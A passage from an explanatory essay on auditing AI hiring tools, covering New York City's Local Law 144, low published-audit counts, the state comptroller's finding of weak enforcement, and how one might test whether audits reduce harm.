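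A card takes little effort to produce and would have helped readers of the HireVue audit. However, disclosing a conflict of interest doesn't remove it, and nobody checks whether the card is accurate. Staufer and colleagues acknowledge this lack of checking and note that other fields deal with it through formal scrutiny and sometimes legal action.

In *The necessity of AI audit standards boards*, Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2025) want a permanent body to decide what counts as a good audit, because written standards go out of date too quickly. They point out that ChatGPT got a new underlying model and the ability to handle images within about a year, so a standard written for the original product would soon have missed much of what it did. Their board would keep revising the standards, involve the people affected, and have auditors examine how a company develops its systems as well as the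 finished product. They cite aviation, nuclear power, accounting and pharmaceuticals as precedents.

These analogies show that such bodies can exist, but they tell us less about whether one would work for AI. Aviation inspectors largely agree on what counts as a crash, but even if a standards board told auditors how to calculate a false positive rate, people would still disagree about whether to equalise it across groups. Manheim and colleagues also warn that companies can capture the bodies that oversee them, and a board that depends on industry for its expertise would be an obvious target.

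### New York makes audits compulsory

New York City has tested a stronger remedy, Local Law 144, which it has enforced since July 2023. The law requires employers that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion to get an independent bias audit every year, publish the results and notify candidates. According to *Auditing Work* (Groves et al., 2024), it was the first law anywhere to require such audits.

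The auditor must report the impact ratio, one of the measures on the FairAware dashboard, for race and gender categories. If a tool shortlists 25% of men and 20% of women, the ratio for women is 0.20/0.25 = 0.8.

The law solves some of the problems the interviews revealed. Employers can't keep the results to themselves, and every audit reports a comparable number. But the employer still hires the auditor. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the city's rules also leave auditors, or whoever sets their standards, to decide how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

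The audits also don't cover age, so even perfect compliance would not have produced the age data that the plaintiffs suing Workday lack. *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, 2025) discusses further problems with the required data and measures. Galdon Clavell founded the audit firm Eticas, and González Sendino is its lead data scientist. Their paper also presents the firm's software for complying with the law, so they have an interest in how cities write such laws, though they know the practical difficulties better than most.

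### Eighteen audits from 391 employers

For *Null Compliance* (2024), researchers checked 391 employers in January 2024 for the required documents. They found that 18 had posted audit results and 13 had posted notices for candidates.

The law covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgement, so the figures don't show that 95% of employers were breaking it. Consumer Reports' *New Research* explains that the city took that phrase to mean that the tool's output is the only factor in a decision, or the most important one, or can override the others. Employers decide for themselves whether their tools qualify. The human resources association SHRM notes that the law's scope changed late in the drafting, and quotes the journalist Hilke Schellmann calling the result "absolutely toothless".

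An employer with no audit on its website might therefore not use such software at all. It might use a tool but let recruiters give other factors more weight, or at least say that they do. It might have abandoned the tool because of the law. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reports that some employers did this. Or it might be breaking the law, perhaps because it disliked the results of its audit.

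The compliance rate depends on how many of the 391 employers the law covered. If it covered all of them, the 18 that posted an audit make the rate about 5%. If it covered 100, including those 18, the rate was 18%, and if it covered only those 18, the rate was 100%. The researchers couldn't tell which figure was closest to the truth, and neither could a job applicant, which is a serious flaw in a law meant to inform applicants.

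Later counts have the same problem. Gerchick and colleagues (2025) tried to collect every public audit and by early November 2024 had found 44 reports, which covered 116 audits. About 2% of Fortune 500 companies, or roughly ten, had a public audit. More of these companies probably used software that the law was meant to cover, but a count of published reports can't show whether they did.

### Checking the enforcers

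A regulator could resolve the ambiguity by asking employers what software they use and how. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, published an audit of the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection and its enforcement of the law. The audit covered July 2023 to June 2025 and found enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

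*NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, an article on a technology company's website, reports that the department reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The comptroller's staff reviewed the same material and found at least 17 potential problems, some of which may turn out to be harmless.

The department had also received only two complaints in two years. But when the comptroller's staff made 12 test calls to the city's helpline about the law, operators directed only three correctly. Twelve calls are too few to estimate the failure rate precisely, but they are enough to show that the number of complaints was a poor measure of the number of problems. According to the comptroller's newsletter, which 100 Percent Bronx (2025) reposted, applicants also often didn't realise that AI had screened them, so many didn't know they had anything to complain about.

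The newsletter adds that the department had particular trouble spotting breaches by employers that disclosed nothing. This gives employers an incentive not to publish, since inspectors can criticise a flawed audit but may never contact an employer that publishes none. The department has agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations, including more proactive reviews, which would help if they also covered employers that disclose nothing.

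New York City also relies on its own agencies to report which AI tools they use. A separate state audit criticised the city for this and for making some risk assessments voluntary, according to Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC's AI governance* (2026).

### Whether anyone is better off

Interviews can show how auditors work and what frustrates them, and compliance counts show whether documents exist. Neither measures whether fewer people are harmed after an audit, and a better impact ratio doesn't establish that fewer are. Suppose the hiring tool above considers 1,000 men and 1,000 women, and shortlists 250 of the men and 200 of the women. The employer could raise the published ratio from 0.8 to 1 by shortlisting 50 fewer men, without shortlisting any more women.

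The best-known evidence that audits improve AI systems comes from Gender Shades, a 2018 audit of commercial software that classified people's gender from photographs. It found much higher error rates for darker-skinned women than for lighter-skinned men. Birhane and colleagues credit it with meaningful improvements to deployed systems, and most audits lack evidence of such an effect. Whether the improvements reduced harm depends on how customers used the software, because more accurate face analysis helps people it previously failed to recognise but doesn't help those who don't want to be recognised.

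A simple comparison before and after an audit could also mislead. Some companies call in auditors after a public scandal, when managers are already under pressure to fix things, so part of any improvement would probably have happened without the audit. Some clients had stopped using the audited systems, which made a second measurement impossible.

A regulator that lacked the staff to inspect every employer could get better evidence of whether audits work by choosing at random which employers to audit this year and which next year. Researchers could then compare how often the two groups wrongly rejected qualified applicants. If audits cut that rate from 15% to 12%, a study would need about 2,000 qualified applicants in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and more if applicants to the same employer tended to get similar results. Someone independent would also have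 to judge who was qualified. Large employers could manage these numbers, but they would have to keep the applications and each applicant's age, race and gender.
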